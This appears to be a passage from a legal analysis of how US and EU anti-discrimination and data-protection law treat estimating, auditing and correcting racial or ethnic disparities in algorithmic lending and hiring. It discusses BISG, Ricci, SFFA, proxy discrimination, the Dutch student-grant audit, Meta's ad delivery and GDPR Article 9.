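Suppose the lender approves anyone who scores 600 or more, but accepts a score of 580 or more from applicants whose BISG probability of being Black is at least 0.8. Two people score 590, and the lender approves one and refuses the other because of their estimated race. Regulation B forbids lenders to consider race in a credit decision, so this is disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1866, which guarantees people of every race the same right to make contracts, would probably support a claim too.

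Guessing applicants' race instead of recording it doesn't help the lender. In the earlier example, the lower cut-off would benefit 400 white applicants with mostly Black profiles and miss 400 Black applicants with mostly white ones, but the lender would still be setting each person's cut-off by a judgment about race. ECOA allows some special lending programs for disadvantaged groups, though the CFPB narrowed this exception in 2026, and an ordinary loan model is not one of those programs.

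Since 1991, Title VII has explicitly forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race.

### What *Ricci* decided

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58.1% of white candidates passed, compared with 31.6% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The city could consider only the top scorers, and all ten who qualified for the eight lieutenant vacancies were white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters who would probably have been promoted then sued the city.

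The Court ruled for them, 5–4. Despite its good intentions, the city had rejected the results because the high scorers were white. An employer may take such a step only if it has "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

The racial gap alone did not meet that standard, although it failed the four-fifths test by a wide margin and nobody disputed that it made a prima facie case. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related, or that an equally valid alternative with less racial impact was available. It had strong evidence of neither. Counting the oral exam for 70% of the score instead of 40% would have let the city consider two Black candidates for lieutenant, but nobody had shown that this weighting was equally valid. The Court added that changing the weighting could well have violated the ban on adjusting scores by race,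 and that grouping similar scores into bands after seeing the results, to help minority candidates, would have violated it.

The Court left employers more freedom before a test takes place, when they may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven's consultants deliberately oversampled minority firefighters when they studied what the jobs involved, and the majority counted this in the exam's favor. The Court also did not object to comparing pass rates by race. It made the comparison itself and said the results "compelled" the city to take a hard look at the exams.

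### The argument that measuring by race is classifying by race

*SFFA* ended the use of race as a factor in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. An argument against any race-conscious measurement relies mostly on *SFFA* and *Ricci*. The full argument has four premises.

1. Racial classification is presumptively unlawful, whatever its purpose. SFFA put it this way: "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it."
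2. Estimating race classifies people. BISG gives everyone a probability of belonging to each of a few broad groups, much like the categories that SFFA called imprecise and, in some cases, arbitrary.
3. Organizations measure racial gaps in order to change them. Harvard's admissions committee tracked the racial make-up of each class, and could give applications from a group extra attention if its numbers fell.
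4. Where places are limited, helping one group costs another. SFFA called admissions "zero-sum" and cited a finding that Harvard's use of race cut the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1%.

On this argument, measurement is the first stage of unequal treatment and needs the same exceptional justification. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, describe the wider shift behind the first premise, reading *Ricci* as part of a move from protecting disadvantaged groups towards a rule that government should not classify people by race at all.

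The federal government now applies much of this reasoning to AI. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) joined a suit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, SB 24-205. In its complaint, the department argues that the law "coerces deployers to engage in demographic-conscious use of AI", citing deployers' duty to monitor outcomes (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*). Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes a further claim, that a duty to prevent disparate outcomes effectively makes companies use race and sex when they build and use models.

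The obvious reply is that an audit doesn't decide who gets a loan. If the lender runs BISG on its finished decisions, the same 5,700 people still have their loans. Both Supreme Court cases were about people gaining or losing something because of race, and here nobody has. In SFFA, the Court criticized universities for assigning students to racial categories "and making admissions decisions based on them", whereas an audit only assigns the categories. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) makes the related point that software researchers often treat any use of a protected attribute as disparate treatment, but the key legal question is whether discriminatory intent motivated the action.

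Given this reply, the second premise is not a reason to forbid audits. If comparing outcomes by race were unlawful in itself, no worker could bring the disparate impact claim that Title VII expressly provides, and mortgage lenders could not obey the rule that requires them to record applicants' race. The Justice Department has a stronger case against Colorado than it would have against the lender, because Colorado is a government bound by the Equal Protection Clause and its law requires companies to act on what they find. The clause does not bind a private lender that audits by choice.

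### When the audit decides which model to use

The reply is harder to maintain once the lender acts on the audit. Suppose its engineers build a second model that predicts repayment equally well and also approves 5,700 applicants. For simplicity, assume the audit measures the gap correctly.

| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 4,800 (60%) | 900 (45%) | 0.75 |
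| Second model | 4,680 (58.5%) | 1,020 (51%) | 0.87 |

The lender adopts the second model because its gap is smaller. At least 120 white applicants who would have got loans under the first model will not get them under the second. Did the lender refuse them because of their race?

Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci* suggests that choosing a lending model because it approves more Black applicants is itself intentional discrimination. He wrote that an employer who avoids an explicit quota but designs its hiring practices to produce the same result still discriminates intentionally, "just one step up the chain". The complaint against Colorado, quoted in PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law*, similarly argues that making a hiring algorithm more favorable to one group necessarily makes it less favorable to another. Venable reports that the CFPB now concentrates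 on finding direct evidence of intentional discrimination, and a lender's memo recommending a model because it approves more Black applicants might look like such evidence.

On the other hand, the second model gives a white applicant and a Black applicant with the same file the same answer. The 120 applicants also have no obvious claim to the first model, since it was no better at predicting who would repay. The firefighters had studied for months for an exam whose rules the city had already announced, and the Court said their injury came partly from the expectations this created, whereas applicants do not prepare for a credit model that the lender has not yet put into use.

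Disparate impact law itself requires this kind of choice. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with a smaller gap will almost always exist. An employer that refuses to adopt such an alternative can lose at the third step of a Title VII case. It would be odd if adopting one made the employer liable for disparate treatment, especially as the majority in *Ricci* wanted to give effect to both prohibitions.

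That makes the choice fairly safe for an employer or mortgage lender that compares equally accurate models before using either. A lender offering personal loans faces more legal risk. Under the CFPB's reading of ECOA, lenders are not liable for discriminatory effects, so this lender cannot defend its choice as a way to avoid that liability. It would instead have to persuade a court that choosing a model by its racial gap is not disparate treatment.

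The timing of a correction also matters. If the lender had already approved people with the first model and then withdrew their loans because too many were white, its position would be close to New Haven's. New Haven lost even though it had recorded every candidate's race. BISG would probably not give the lender a strong basis in evidence, because names and addresses are often consistent with anything from a large racial gap to none.

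### Training with race as a constraint

An ordinary training process adjusts a model's weights to make its prediction errors as small as possible. A constrained process might instead minimize

prediction error + λ × estimated racial gap,

where λ (lambda) sets how much the gap matters. At zero, training ignores race. As λ rises, the software gives up more accuracy to narrow the gap. The lender needs BISG only during training, and the finished model does not use anyone's race when it scores an application.

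In one sense this is a faster way to choose between models, because the software compares thousands of candidates instead of two. But a high λ can leave the lender with a less accurate model, and then the lender can't argue that the applicants who lost out had no better claim under the alternative model. The software may also narrow the gap by rewarding inputs because they are more common among Black applicants, for instance by adding points for certain postcodes. The lender would then have created a decision proxy to favor a group, which Regulation B's new commentary still forbids.

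*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan 2025) surveys legal scholars' disagreement about such methods. Pauline Kim argues that some ways of removing bias from a model are not discrimination and need no special justification. Jason Bent thinks race-aware methods need the kind of justification that courts require for affirmative action, which has become much harder to give since SFFA. Sandra Mayson warns that using race in a model may be intentional discrimination.

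According to *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022), employers risk a disparate impact claim if their algorithm ignores race and a disparate treatment claim if it takes race into account. The paper proposes ranking candidates by a partial order, which can leave two people unranked relative to each other when the evidence does not clearly separate them. An employer would be wise to adopt this method before seeing any scores, since a court might otherwise compare it to the banding that *Ricci* ruled out.

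### When a neutral variable counts as a stand-in for race

Under disparate treatment law, a decision proxy is unlawful if it is used for a discriminatory reason, not merely because it correlates with race. Fagan cites *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), in which the Supreme Court let a town keep out multi-family housing, despite the indirect effect on minorities, because nobody had proved a discriminatory purpose. Sometimes the choice of variable is good evidence of purpose. The Court gave an example in a later case, remarking that a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews.

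The Justice Department's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) applies this mainly to diversity programs. It calls a neutral criterion an unlawful proxy if an organization intentionally uses it as a substitute for a protected attribute and either:

- selects it because it correlates with or replicates that attribute
- applies it with intent to advantage or disadvantage people by that attribute

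The guidance's examples include recruiting in particular areas chosen mainly for their racial make-up, and asking applicants about obstacles they have overcome in a way that rewards experiences tied to race. It warns that "intent to influence demographic representation risks violating federal law". A lender that adds points for mostly Black postcodes to raise Black approvals would fail this test, as would one that deducts points to avoid Black borrowers.

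The Justice Department's guidance does not settle the law, and the practices it recommends are not binding. It says organizations should "rigorously evaluate and document" whether a neutral criterion is a proxy for race or sex before adopting it. Census figures might be enough to test postcodes, but for most inputs the lender would have to compare applicants' data with their recorded or estimated race. Under the broadest version of the classification argument, that comparison would itself be unlawful.

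Fagan thinks courts still lack a clear test and proposes three possibilities.

- A no-proxy rule would ban a variable that almost perfectly substitutes for race when other variables can do the same job. A highly segregated high school is his example. He expects such cases to be rare.
- A comparative rule would require the model with the least "proxy power" among those that achieve the same goal. If two credit models are both 95% accurate, and race indirectly explains 8% of the variation in repayment in one and 5% in the other, the lender should use the second.
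- A cap would treat any model below a fixed level of proxy power, perhaps 5%, as acceptable, so that courts need not argue over small differences.

Fagan suggests that an analyst could in some cases measure proxy power with R-squared, the share of variation in an outcome that a model explains. If the inputs explain 65% of the variation in repayment, and adding race raises this to 70%, he attributes the additional 5% to race.

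This calculation can give the strongest proxies the lowest scores. It measures how much adding race to the model raises R-squared, and that increase is zero if the other inputs already predict race perfectly. In Fagan's example, a bank predicts default from changes of surname and numbers of joint accounts, which together are a perfect proxy for marital status. Adding marital status to that model would not raise R-squared, so these inputs would score zero. A court would do better to ask how well the inputs predict the protected attribute and how much the model relies on that information.

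### Can a model without close proxies discriminate?

In 2019 HUD proposed a defense for companies facing disparate impact claims over a model. A company could defeat a claim by showing that no important input was a substitute or "close proxy" for a protected attribute, and that the model predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk.

Rieke, Koepke and Janardan (2019), in *Comments to the Department of Housing and Urban Development on Disparate Impact*, objected on behalf of Upturn, a technology and civil rights non-profit. They pointed out that "close proxy" had no agreed definition, and that inputs that look harmless separately can produce a disparity together. They suggested this might explain the racial disparities in COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending without using race. Bias can also come from the training data, as when a face recognition system learns mostly from white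 men's faces.

An example shows how weak inputs combine. Suppose a fifth of the lender's applicants are Black, and its model uses a number of yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as whether they have a store card. Each fact is true of 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white ones, and within each group the facts are independent of each other. Learning that one fact is true of an applicant raises the probability that they are Black only from 20% to 27%. The correlation between any one fact and race is about 0.16, which few people would call close.

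Now suppose the model refuses anyone for whom more than half of the facts are true.

| Number of facts | Black applicants refused | White applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With 25 facts, the model refuses 85% of Black applicants and 15% of white ones, although an expert who checked the inputs one by one would find no close proxy for race. Together, the facts can also indicate an individual applicant's race. Each true fact multiplies the odds that an applicant is Black by 1.5, and each false one divides them by 1.5. If 18 of the 25 are true, the probability rises from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 96% (about 22 to 1). Real inputs overlap, so 25 of them would usually reveal less, but a credit model may have hundreds.

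HUD's proposed defense therefore used the wrong test. Approval rates are certain to be equal across racial groups only if the inputs, taken together, carry no information about race. Income and debt alone would break that condition. Even if it held, the model could make more mistakes about one group than another.

The personal lender's 25-fact model would probably not be disparate treatment, because nobody chose the facts for their connection with race. Any claim would have to be about the model's effects, so it would depend on state law or on a court rejecting the CFPB's view of ECOA. The lender could run such a model for years without noticing the problem, which shows up only when someone compares outcomes by race. HUD's proposal said the department did not encourage companies to collect data on race, and Rieke and colleagues warned that this would discourage companies from testing their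 models at all.

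## How EU courts and equality bodies accept proof without individual ethnic data

In the EU, a company may have to defend its decisions even if nobody has compared its outcomes by ethnic group. The claimant needs enough evidence for a court to presume discrimination, and the company must then prove that it did not discriminate. Most of the rules on what counts as enough evidence come from the Court of Justice of the European Union. National courts send it questions about EU law and then apply its answers to the facts, so a claimant can get a favourable ruling from the Court of Justice and still lose the case in the national court.

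### What shifts the burden of proof

Under Article 8 of the Race Equality Directive, the claimant must establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination occurred. The respondent must then prove that it did not discriminate. The directives on sex, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation contain a similar rule. The rule does not cover criminal cases, and member states need not apply it where the court itself investigates the facts.

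The claimant still has to prove the facts she relies on, but not that discrimination is the only explanation for them. The rule covers both indirect discrimination and direct discrimination, the EU counterpart of disparate treatment. This is an advantage over US law, where a worker alleging disparate treatment has to persuade the court of the employer's motive. A respondent generally has to disprove a presumption of direct discrimination, because the Race Equality Directive allows very few justifications. If the presumption is of indirect discrimination, the respondent can also try to justify the practice.

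LawEuro's *Role of statistics and other data* (2019) explains that statistics are most useful for proving indirect discrimination. But the directive's preamble leaves the method of proof to national law, which may allow "any means including on the basis of statistical evidence".

A respondent's own statements can serve as evidence of discrimination. In one Danish case, an architecture firm told a woman of Russian origin that it could not hire Russians because of the war in Ukraine. Denmark's Equal Treatment Board (Ligebehandlingsnævnet) held that this explanation raised a presumption of discrimination and found in her favor. In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian company that fitted garage doors said publicly that he would not hire immigrants because customers did not want them in their homes. The Court of Justice held that such statements could raise a presumption of a directly discriminatory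 hiring policy, even with no identifiable victim. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that its actual hiring differed from those statements.

Such remarks are rare when software makes the decision, so a claimant will usually have to show an effect. In *O'Flynn* (1996), the Court held that a rule can indirectly discriminate against migrant workers if it is liable to affect them more than national workers, even without proof that it has done so. When claimants use statistics, the gap has to be large enough. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a British rule requiring two years' service before a worker could claim unfair dismissal, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought that these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women met the rule, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted over a long period.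 The lender's ratio of 0.75 would be stronger evidence, but no one can calculate it.

### Opaque systems, withheld files and missing figures

In *Danfoss* (1989), the employer, a Danish manufacturer, paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage but added individual supplements based on criteria such as flexibility and training. Women's average pay was 6.85% lower than men's, and workers could not tell how the employer had applied each criterion to them. The Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and a woman shows that, across a relatively large number of employees, women earn less than men on average, the employer must prove that the system is not discriminatory.

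*Danfoss* would help applicants challenge the lender's score, since they cannot see how its hundreds of inputs combine, but only if they could first show a gap between ethnic groups. The claimants in *Danfoss* could show a gap in average pay between men and women because each employee's sex was known. Because the company's pay system was opaque, they did not have to show which criterion caused the gap. A claimant who alleges ethnic discrimination by a lender with no ethnic data has no such averages to compare.

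A rejected loan applicant could ask the lender for its files, but *Meister* (2012) gives her no right to see them. Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer, applied twice to a German company for a post that matched her qualifications. The company rejected her both times and would not say whom it had hired or why. The Court of Justice held that EU discrimination law did not entitle her to that information, but that a refusal to disclose anything at all may be one of the facts that together raise a presumption of discrimination. Other relevant facts were that the company did not dispute her qualifications and had twice declined to interview her. The German courts applied the ruling and Meister lost in 2013, so the company's refusal to disclose was not enough by itself.

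The third difficulty is that claimants may be unable to get figures on the people affected. In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), a researcher at the Medical University of Vienna challenged an Austrian law that let universities keep part-time staff on successive fixed-term contracts for longer than full-time staff. She argued that this disadvantaged women, who were much more likely to work part time, and relied on figures for the Austrian labour market as a whole. The Court of Justice held that she did not need statistics on the workers covered by the law if she could not get them, or could get them only with difficulty. Kager (2020), in *An undefined number of consecutive fixed-term contracts*, summarizes the ruling as finding that the Austrian rule could discriminate against part-time workers and indirectly against women.

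The holding concerns what a claimant must produce at the first step. The Court did not decide that general figures always suffice, and it left the Austrian court to assess the claimant's figures. The reasoning should also apply to ethnic origin, because the Race Equality Directive words the burden of proof in almost the same way. General figures on ethnicity are harder to find, however. Official statistics show how many women work part time in every member state, but few countries publish comparable figures by ethnic group. Even where such figures exist, they would not show how a private credit score varies between groups, and the same problem arises in using *Dothard* against the lender.

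The Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had until June 2026 to implement, goes further than *Danfoss* on pay. An employer that breaches its transparency duties generally has to prove that it did not discriminate, even if the worker has not first established a presumption of discrimination. No equivalent rule applies to lenders.

### A neighbourhood and a birthplace

A claimant without ethnic data may have to rely on a proxy, and the Court of Justice accepted a neighbourhood as one in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). Anelia Nikolova ran a shop in Gizdova, a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. The electricity company CHEZ had put the district's meters on pylons six to seven metres up, where customers could not read them, but placed meters in other districts at about 1.7 metres. The company said it did this to prevent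 tampering and illegal connections.

Nikolova was not Roma herself, and everyone in Gizdova had the same high meters. The Court held that she could bring a claim because the directive also protects people who suffer a discriminatory measure alongside the group it targets. The fact that non-Roma people also lived in the district did not rule out direct discrimination, since the company might have chosen the district because most of its residents were Roma.

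The Court told the Bulgarian judges to consider evidence beyond the make-up of one district when deciding whether to presume direct discrimination. The Bulgarian equality commission reported that CHEZ mounted meters high up only in districts known to be mainly Roma. CHEZ had said in other cases that it believed Roma were responsible for most of the tampering, but it had not produced evidence of the damage. The practice was also compulsory, lasting and applied to every household, whether or not anyone there had tampered with a meter. Training slides from the legal academy ERA say that, to rebut a presumption, the company would have to show that the practice had nothing to do with the residents being mainly Roma.

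If the practice was neutral, it would still be indirect discrimination unless CHEZ could justify it. The Court accepted that preventing fraud and accidents was a legitimate aim, but indicated that the stigma and residents' inability to read their own meters outweighed it. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court. Before that court ruled, the company agreed with a Bulgarian legal organization to move the meters to an acceptable height, according to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*.

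Two years later the Court rejected a claim based on birthplace. In *Jyske Finans A/S v Ligebehandlingsnævnet* (2017), Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, applied for a car loan with his partner. His driving licence showed where he was born. The lender asked him for a passport or residence permit as further identification, as it did with everyone born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). It did not ask his Danish-born partner for further identification. The Danish equality board awarded him compensation for indirect discrimination.

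The Court of Justice found that the rule did not treat people differently, directly or indirectly, based on ethnic origin. It said that ethnic origin depends on several factors, such as nationality, religion, language and cultural background. Birthplace may be one of them, but it cannot by itself establish someone's ethnicity, because a country may have many ethnic groups. Huskic argued that his own ethnicity did not matter because the rule spared people of Danish ethnicity. The Court rejected this argument because indirect discrimination requires a disadvantage to people of a particular ethnic origin, and the rule applied to everyone born outside the EU and EFTA.

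The claim in *CHEZ* concerned one identifiable ethnic group, and the company's conduct and statements suggested that it had that group in mind. The neighbourhood was evidence of why CHEZ acted and who bore the burden, and nobody had to use it to decide any resident's ethnicity. In *Jyske Finans*, birthplace was the only link to ethnicity, and the rule covered people from most of the world. The accuracy of the two proxies has little to do with the difference between the rulings, since many people in a mainly Roma district are not Roma, as Nikolova's case shows.

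A European lender that marks down postcodes where most residents are Roma would therefore be closer to *CHEZ*, especially if its records show that it knew who lived there. A rule that marks down everyone born outside Europe would be closer to *Jyske Finans*. This result is awkward because that rule affects people of more ethnic groups.

### "Non-Western" origin in Danish housing law

The Court returned to the problem on 18 December 2025, in case C-417/23. Danish law designates certain deprived public housing areas as "transformation areas" if "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half the residents for the last five years. Landlords there must reduce the share of public family housing by 2030, which can mean ending people's leases. "Western" covers the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and a few small or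 neighbouring European states, so people from Japan, Somalia and Brazil all count as non-Western.

EU Law Analysis (2026) recounts that tenants in Slagelse challenged the termination of their leases, and tenants in Copenhagen challenged the ministerial approval of their area's development plan. The Danish High Court asked the Court of Justice whether the criterion was based on ethnic origin. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice, thought that it was and that the law discriminated directly.

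The Court did not go as far. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the Court repeated that neither nationality nor country of birth is enough to establish someone's ethnic origin. But it held that a criterion can be directly or inseparably linked to ethnic origin even if it covers several ethnic groups, and that the legislation's preparatory documents may help to show the link. For indirect discrimination, the disadvantage does not have to fall on a single ethnic group. This removes one of the obstacles in *Jyske Finans*, although a claimant still needs evidence beyond birthplace.

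The ruling also suggests a way to show less favourable treatment without individual data. The Danish court was to compare transformation areas with areas that were similarly deprived but below the 50% threshold. If residents of transformation areas faced a greater risk of losing their homes, that could count as less favourable treatment, as could stigmatizing language in the law. Anyone arguing that the law promoted social cohesion would have to explain why it did not cover the other deprived areas. The Court left the decision to the Danish judges, but Atalay (2026) points out in *When Context Disappears* that it also reasoned about how they could reach one.

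Denmark's Supreme Court ruled in a separate dispute on 23 November 2026. According to B.T.'s *Højesteret* (2026), the housing association Boliggården adopted a plan in 2019 to get the Nøjsomhed estate in Helsingør off the government's list, and in January 2020 it told tenants in seven stairwells that they would have to leave. The Supreme Court found no direct discrimination and no basis in the case for finding indirect discrimination. It upheld a 2022 High Court judgment. The Local reported at the time of that judgment that two of the three High Court judges had found it unproven that ethnicity was the reason for the evictions, and that all three agreed that "non-Western" did not describe one ethnic group. After the December 2025 ruling, that last point alone could no longer defeat a claim.

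In the summary of the judgment on its website, *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (2026), Højesteret describes the use of the criterion in the housing law as neither direct nor indirect discrimination. This is broader than the wording that B.T. quotes, which is limited to what the evidence in this case could show. A tenant with better evidence would therefore prefer the wording in B.T.

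Missing ethnic data appears to have been part of the dispute. *Almen Modstand* (Larsen, 2026), an article in a left-wing newspaper sympathetic to the tenants, quotes the court as finding that the landlord had no information on residents' nationality or ethnicity, and still has none. A spokesman for the campaign group Almen Modstand found that hard to accept, since the law applied to the estate because of its residents' origins. The landlord's lack of data is relevant to whether it chose these tenants because of their ethnicity, but it is a weak defence against a claim about effects, because the Danish state must already count residents by origin to apply the 50% test. The classification is still in use, although the number of designated areas fell from five to four in 2026. *Ekspert advarer mod dansk parallelsamfundslov* (Gammelgaard, 2026) reports sharp criticism of it abroad.

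### The Dutch student-grant audit

An audit in the Netherlands showed how official records can measure a disparity that the organization under scrutiny cannot measure itself. DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 it used a risk profile that scored students by their type of education, their age and the distance between their address and their parents'. Younger students, those in vocational education and those living close to their parents tended to score higher. DUO staff used the scores in choosing whose living arrangements to investigate, and an investigation could include a home visit. A student whom DUO judged to be living at home had to repay money and could face a fine.

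None of the three criteria mentions origin, and DUO did not record it. In June 2023, Dutch journalists reported that nearly all the accused students whose lawyers they had contacted had a migration background. That was a reason to investigate, but students who hire lawyers may differ from the other accused students. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, stopped the use of the profile and commissioned research. In March 2024 he apologized on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination.

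Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, then measured the disparity with help from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which holds records of where residents and their parents were born. The office supplied aggregate figures on the origins of more than 300,000 students, broken down by how DUO had treated them. In May 2024 the auditors reported that students with a non-European migration background had more often received a high automated risk score, and that staff had also selected them more often for a home visit.

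In November 2024 the Dutch government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. It decided to return the recovered grants and fines even to students who had broken the rules, because DUO had selected them unlawfully. The data protection authority also found that the profile was discriminatory.

The lender could use the same design if it operated in a country with suitable records. It would send the statistics office a list of the 5,700 people it approved and a list of the 4,300 it refused. The office would match both lists to its own records and return a table like this one.

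| Origin | Approved | Refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside Europe | 900 | 1,100 | 45% |
| All others | 4,800 | 3,200 | 60% |

The lender learns that the ratio is 0.75, but not which of its applicants were born outside Europe or have parents who were. The office links each outcome to a recorded origin, so the bias that affects BISG estimates does not arise, although the records may contain errors or miss some people.

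The design still needs safeguards. If the table showed that all the refused applicants had origins outside Europe, the lender would know the origin of everyone it had refused. It could also submit the same lists twice, leaving out one person the second time, and work out that person's origin from the difference. Statistics offices therefore tend to round their counts and withhold small ones. Rounding to the nearest ten would change the 45% rate above by at most about a quarter of a percentage point, but in a group of 20 with nine approvals and eleven refusals, it would turn 45% into 50%.

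Migration background is also not the same as ethnic origin. The Dutch category combines people from Morocco, Suriname, China and many other countries, and it depends on birthplace, which is insufficient by itself under *Jyske Finans*. The Dutch government accepted that it had discriminated, so no court had to decide whether the figures would have raised a presumption of discrimination. A defendant that contested the case would probably argue that migration background is not ethnic origin, and the claimant would rely on C-417/23 in reply. Her case would also be stronger with separate figures for people of, for example, Moroccan or Turkish origin, if each group was large enough.

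The audit depended on the Netherlands having central records and a public body willing to have its data checked. France has no comparable statistics by ethnic origin, and a rejected applicant cannot make a private lender send its files to a statistics office. Data protection law also limits the use of ethnic data, though in the Dutch audit the individual records stay with an office that must keep them confidential.

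### Meta's job advertisements

When a company already holds data on the protected attribute, outsiders can sometimes get the evidence by using its service. The campaign group Global Witness bought Facebook advertisements for real jobs and targeted them at adults in a given country, without selecting by sex. According to the figures Meta gives advertisers on who saw each advertisement, Facebook showed vacancies for mechanics mostly to men, for example, and those for preschool teachers mostly to women.

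The Dutch women's rights organization Bureau Clara Wichmann took the Dutch results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, one of the equality bodies that EU law requires member states to set up to help people who face discrimination. In February 2025 the institute found that Meta had discriminated on the basis of sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. The tests had raised a presumption of discrimination, and Meta had not disproved it or justified the practice. The institute also held that Meta should have monitored its algorithm for this effect and corrected it.

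France's equality body, the Defender of Rights, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 after a complaint from Global Witness and two French women's organizations. It based its finding of indirect discrimination on the tests in France and on how Meta's delivery system works. It gave Meta three months to report what it would do, and Meta said it disagreed with the finding.

The evidence resembles that in *Danfoss*. The claimants could not see how the system chose its audience, but they could show a large gap between men and women and left Meta to explain it. Meta's most likely explanation is that the software shows each advertisement to the people with the highest chance of clicking on it. That may well be true, but Meta would still have to show that maximizing clicks is a legitimate aim that it cannot achieve in a less discriminatory way.

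The tests covered only a few advertisements, and they show who saw a vacancy, not who applied or was hired. Neither body's decision is legally binding, so a claimant who wants damages or an enforceable order has to go to court, where Meta could challenge the sampling. The same test would not reveal a disparity by ethnic origin, because Meta's reports to advertisers break audiences down by age and sex but not by ethnicity. Under its US housing settlement, Meta estimated ethnicity using BISG, but few European countries have the data to do the same.

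## When an inferred attribute counts as special-category data in the EU

A European lender with a reliable table linking surnames to ethnic background could estimate its applicants' ethnicity much as American analysts do with BISG. Those estimates may be special-category data, which Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the lender to process unless an exception applies. Since 2022 the Court of Justice (CJEU) has read that prohibition broadly, so it can cover information that someone could only deduce from the data, even if the deduction is uncertain or wrong.

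### Three rulings on deduction

In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the CJEU considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of bodies receiving public money to declare their private interests. The state published much of each declaration online, including the name of the declarant's spouse or partner. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can often tell from it whether the declarant is gay. The Court held that publishing the name was processing of special-category data, because a reader could reach the sensitive fact by "comparison or deduction".

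Article 9 covers data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. The Court in that case read both words broadly, although "concerning" might suggest a more direct link. It also accepted that "revealing" naturally includes indirect disclosure, so the text covers inferred ethnic origin more clearly than it covered OT's inferred sexual orientation.

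In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), Germany's competition authority objected to Facebook's owner collecting data on users' visits to other websites and apps and linking the data to their accounts. Visiting a dating app or a political party's website might reveal sensitive information about the visitor. The CJEU held that Article 9 applies if the data allow such information to be revealed about the user or anyone else, regardless of whether the information is correct or the company wants it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive.

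The Court left the German judges to decide whether Meta's data revealed special-category information. Barczentewicz complains in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2* that the Court gave them little guidance.

In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the CJEU held that customers' order details for pharmacy-only medicines were health data, even if it was only probable that the medicines were for the customer. A German pharmacist had sued a competitor who sold the medicines through Amazon, where customers entered their name, delivery address and details of the medicine. Someone might deduce a customer's state of health from these details, but the deduction was uncertain because the medicines needed no prescription and might have been for a relative. Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* points out that the Court's Advocate General had advised the opposite.

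None of these cases involved ethnic origin or a statistical estimate, and the Court has not said how probable an inference must be for the data to count as special-category data. Many surnames are poor evidence of ethnicity, unlike a medicine order, which is usually fair evidence of someone's health.

### From a stored surname to a wrong guess

Suppose that 90% of people with the surname Yilmaz in the lender's country have a Turkish background. The rulings suggest the following answers.

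| What the lender does | Does Article 9 apply? |
|---|---|
| Stores the surname in a customer file | Probably not |
| Gives the applicant a 0.9 probability of having a Turkish background | Almost certainly |
| Compares approval rates between large postcodes, using published population figures | Probably not |
| Copies the postcode figure into each applicant's file as an estimate of ethnicity | Depends on how revealing the figure is |
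| Calculates the 0.9 probability and deletes it at once | Almost certainly |
| Gives the same probability to someone with no Turkish background | Almost certainly |

On a literal reading, even the stored surname would fall under Article 9, whatever the lender's purpose, because someone could deduce a Turkish background from it. Nearly every customer file in Europe would then contain special-category data. The CJEU has not gone that far. In *Lindenapotheke*, it described names and addresses as personal data, and found health data only because each order linked a name and address to a medicine.

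The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, made a similar distinction in its 2021 guidelines on targeting social media users. Article 9 applies when an organisation draws a sensitive inference, but not automatically when it only holds data that could support one.

The postcode cases depend on whether the figure describes an area or a person. A figure showing that 30% of a postcode's residents have a Turkish background describes the area. The lender can compare approval rates between such areas with only an ordinary legal basis for handling its applicants' addresses and outcomes. Once it copies the figure into an applicant's file as an estimate of her ethnicity, the figure becomes information about her. A 30% figure reveals little, but a 95% figure reveals more than most surnames do. A full Dutch postcode covers only about 20 addresses,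 so even an area figure comes close to describing the people who live there.

### Does scoring names always fall under Article 9?

The argument that it does has five premises.

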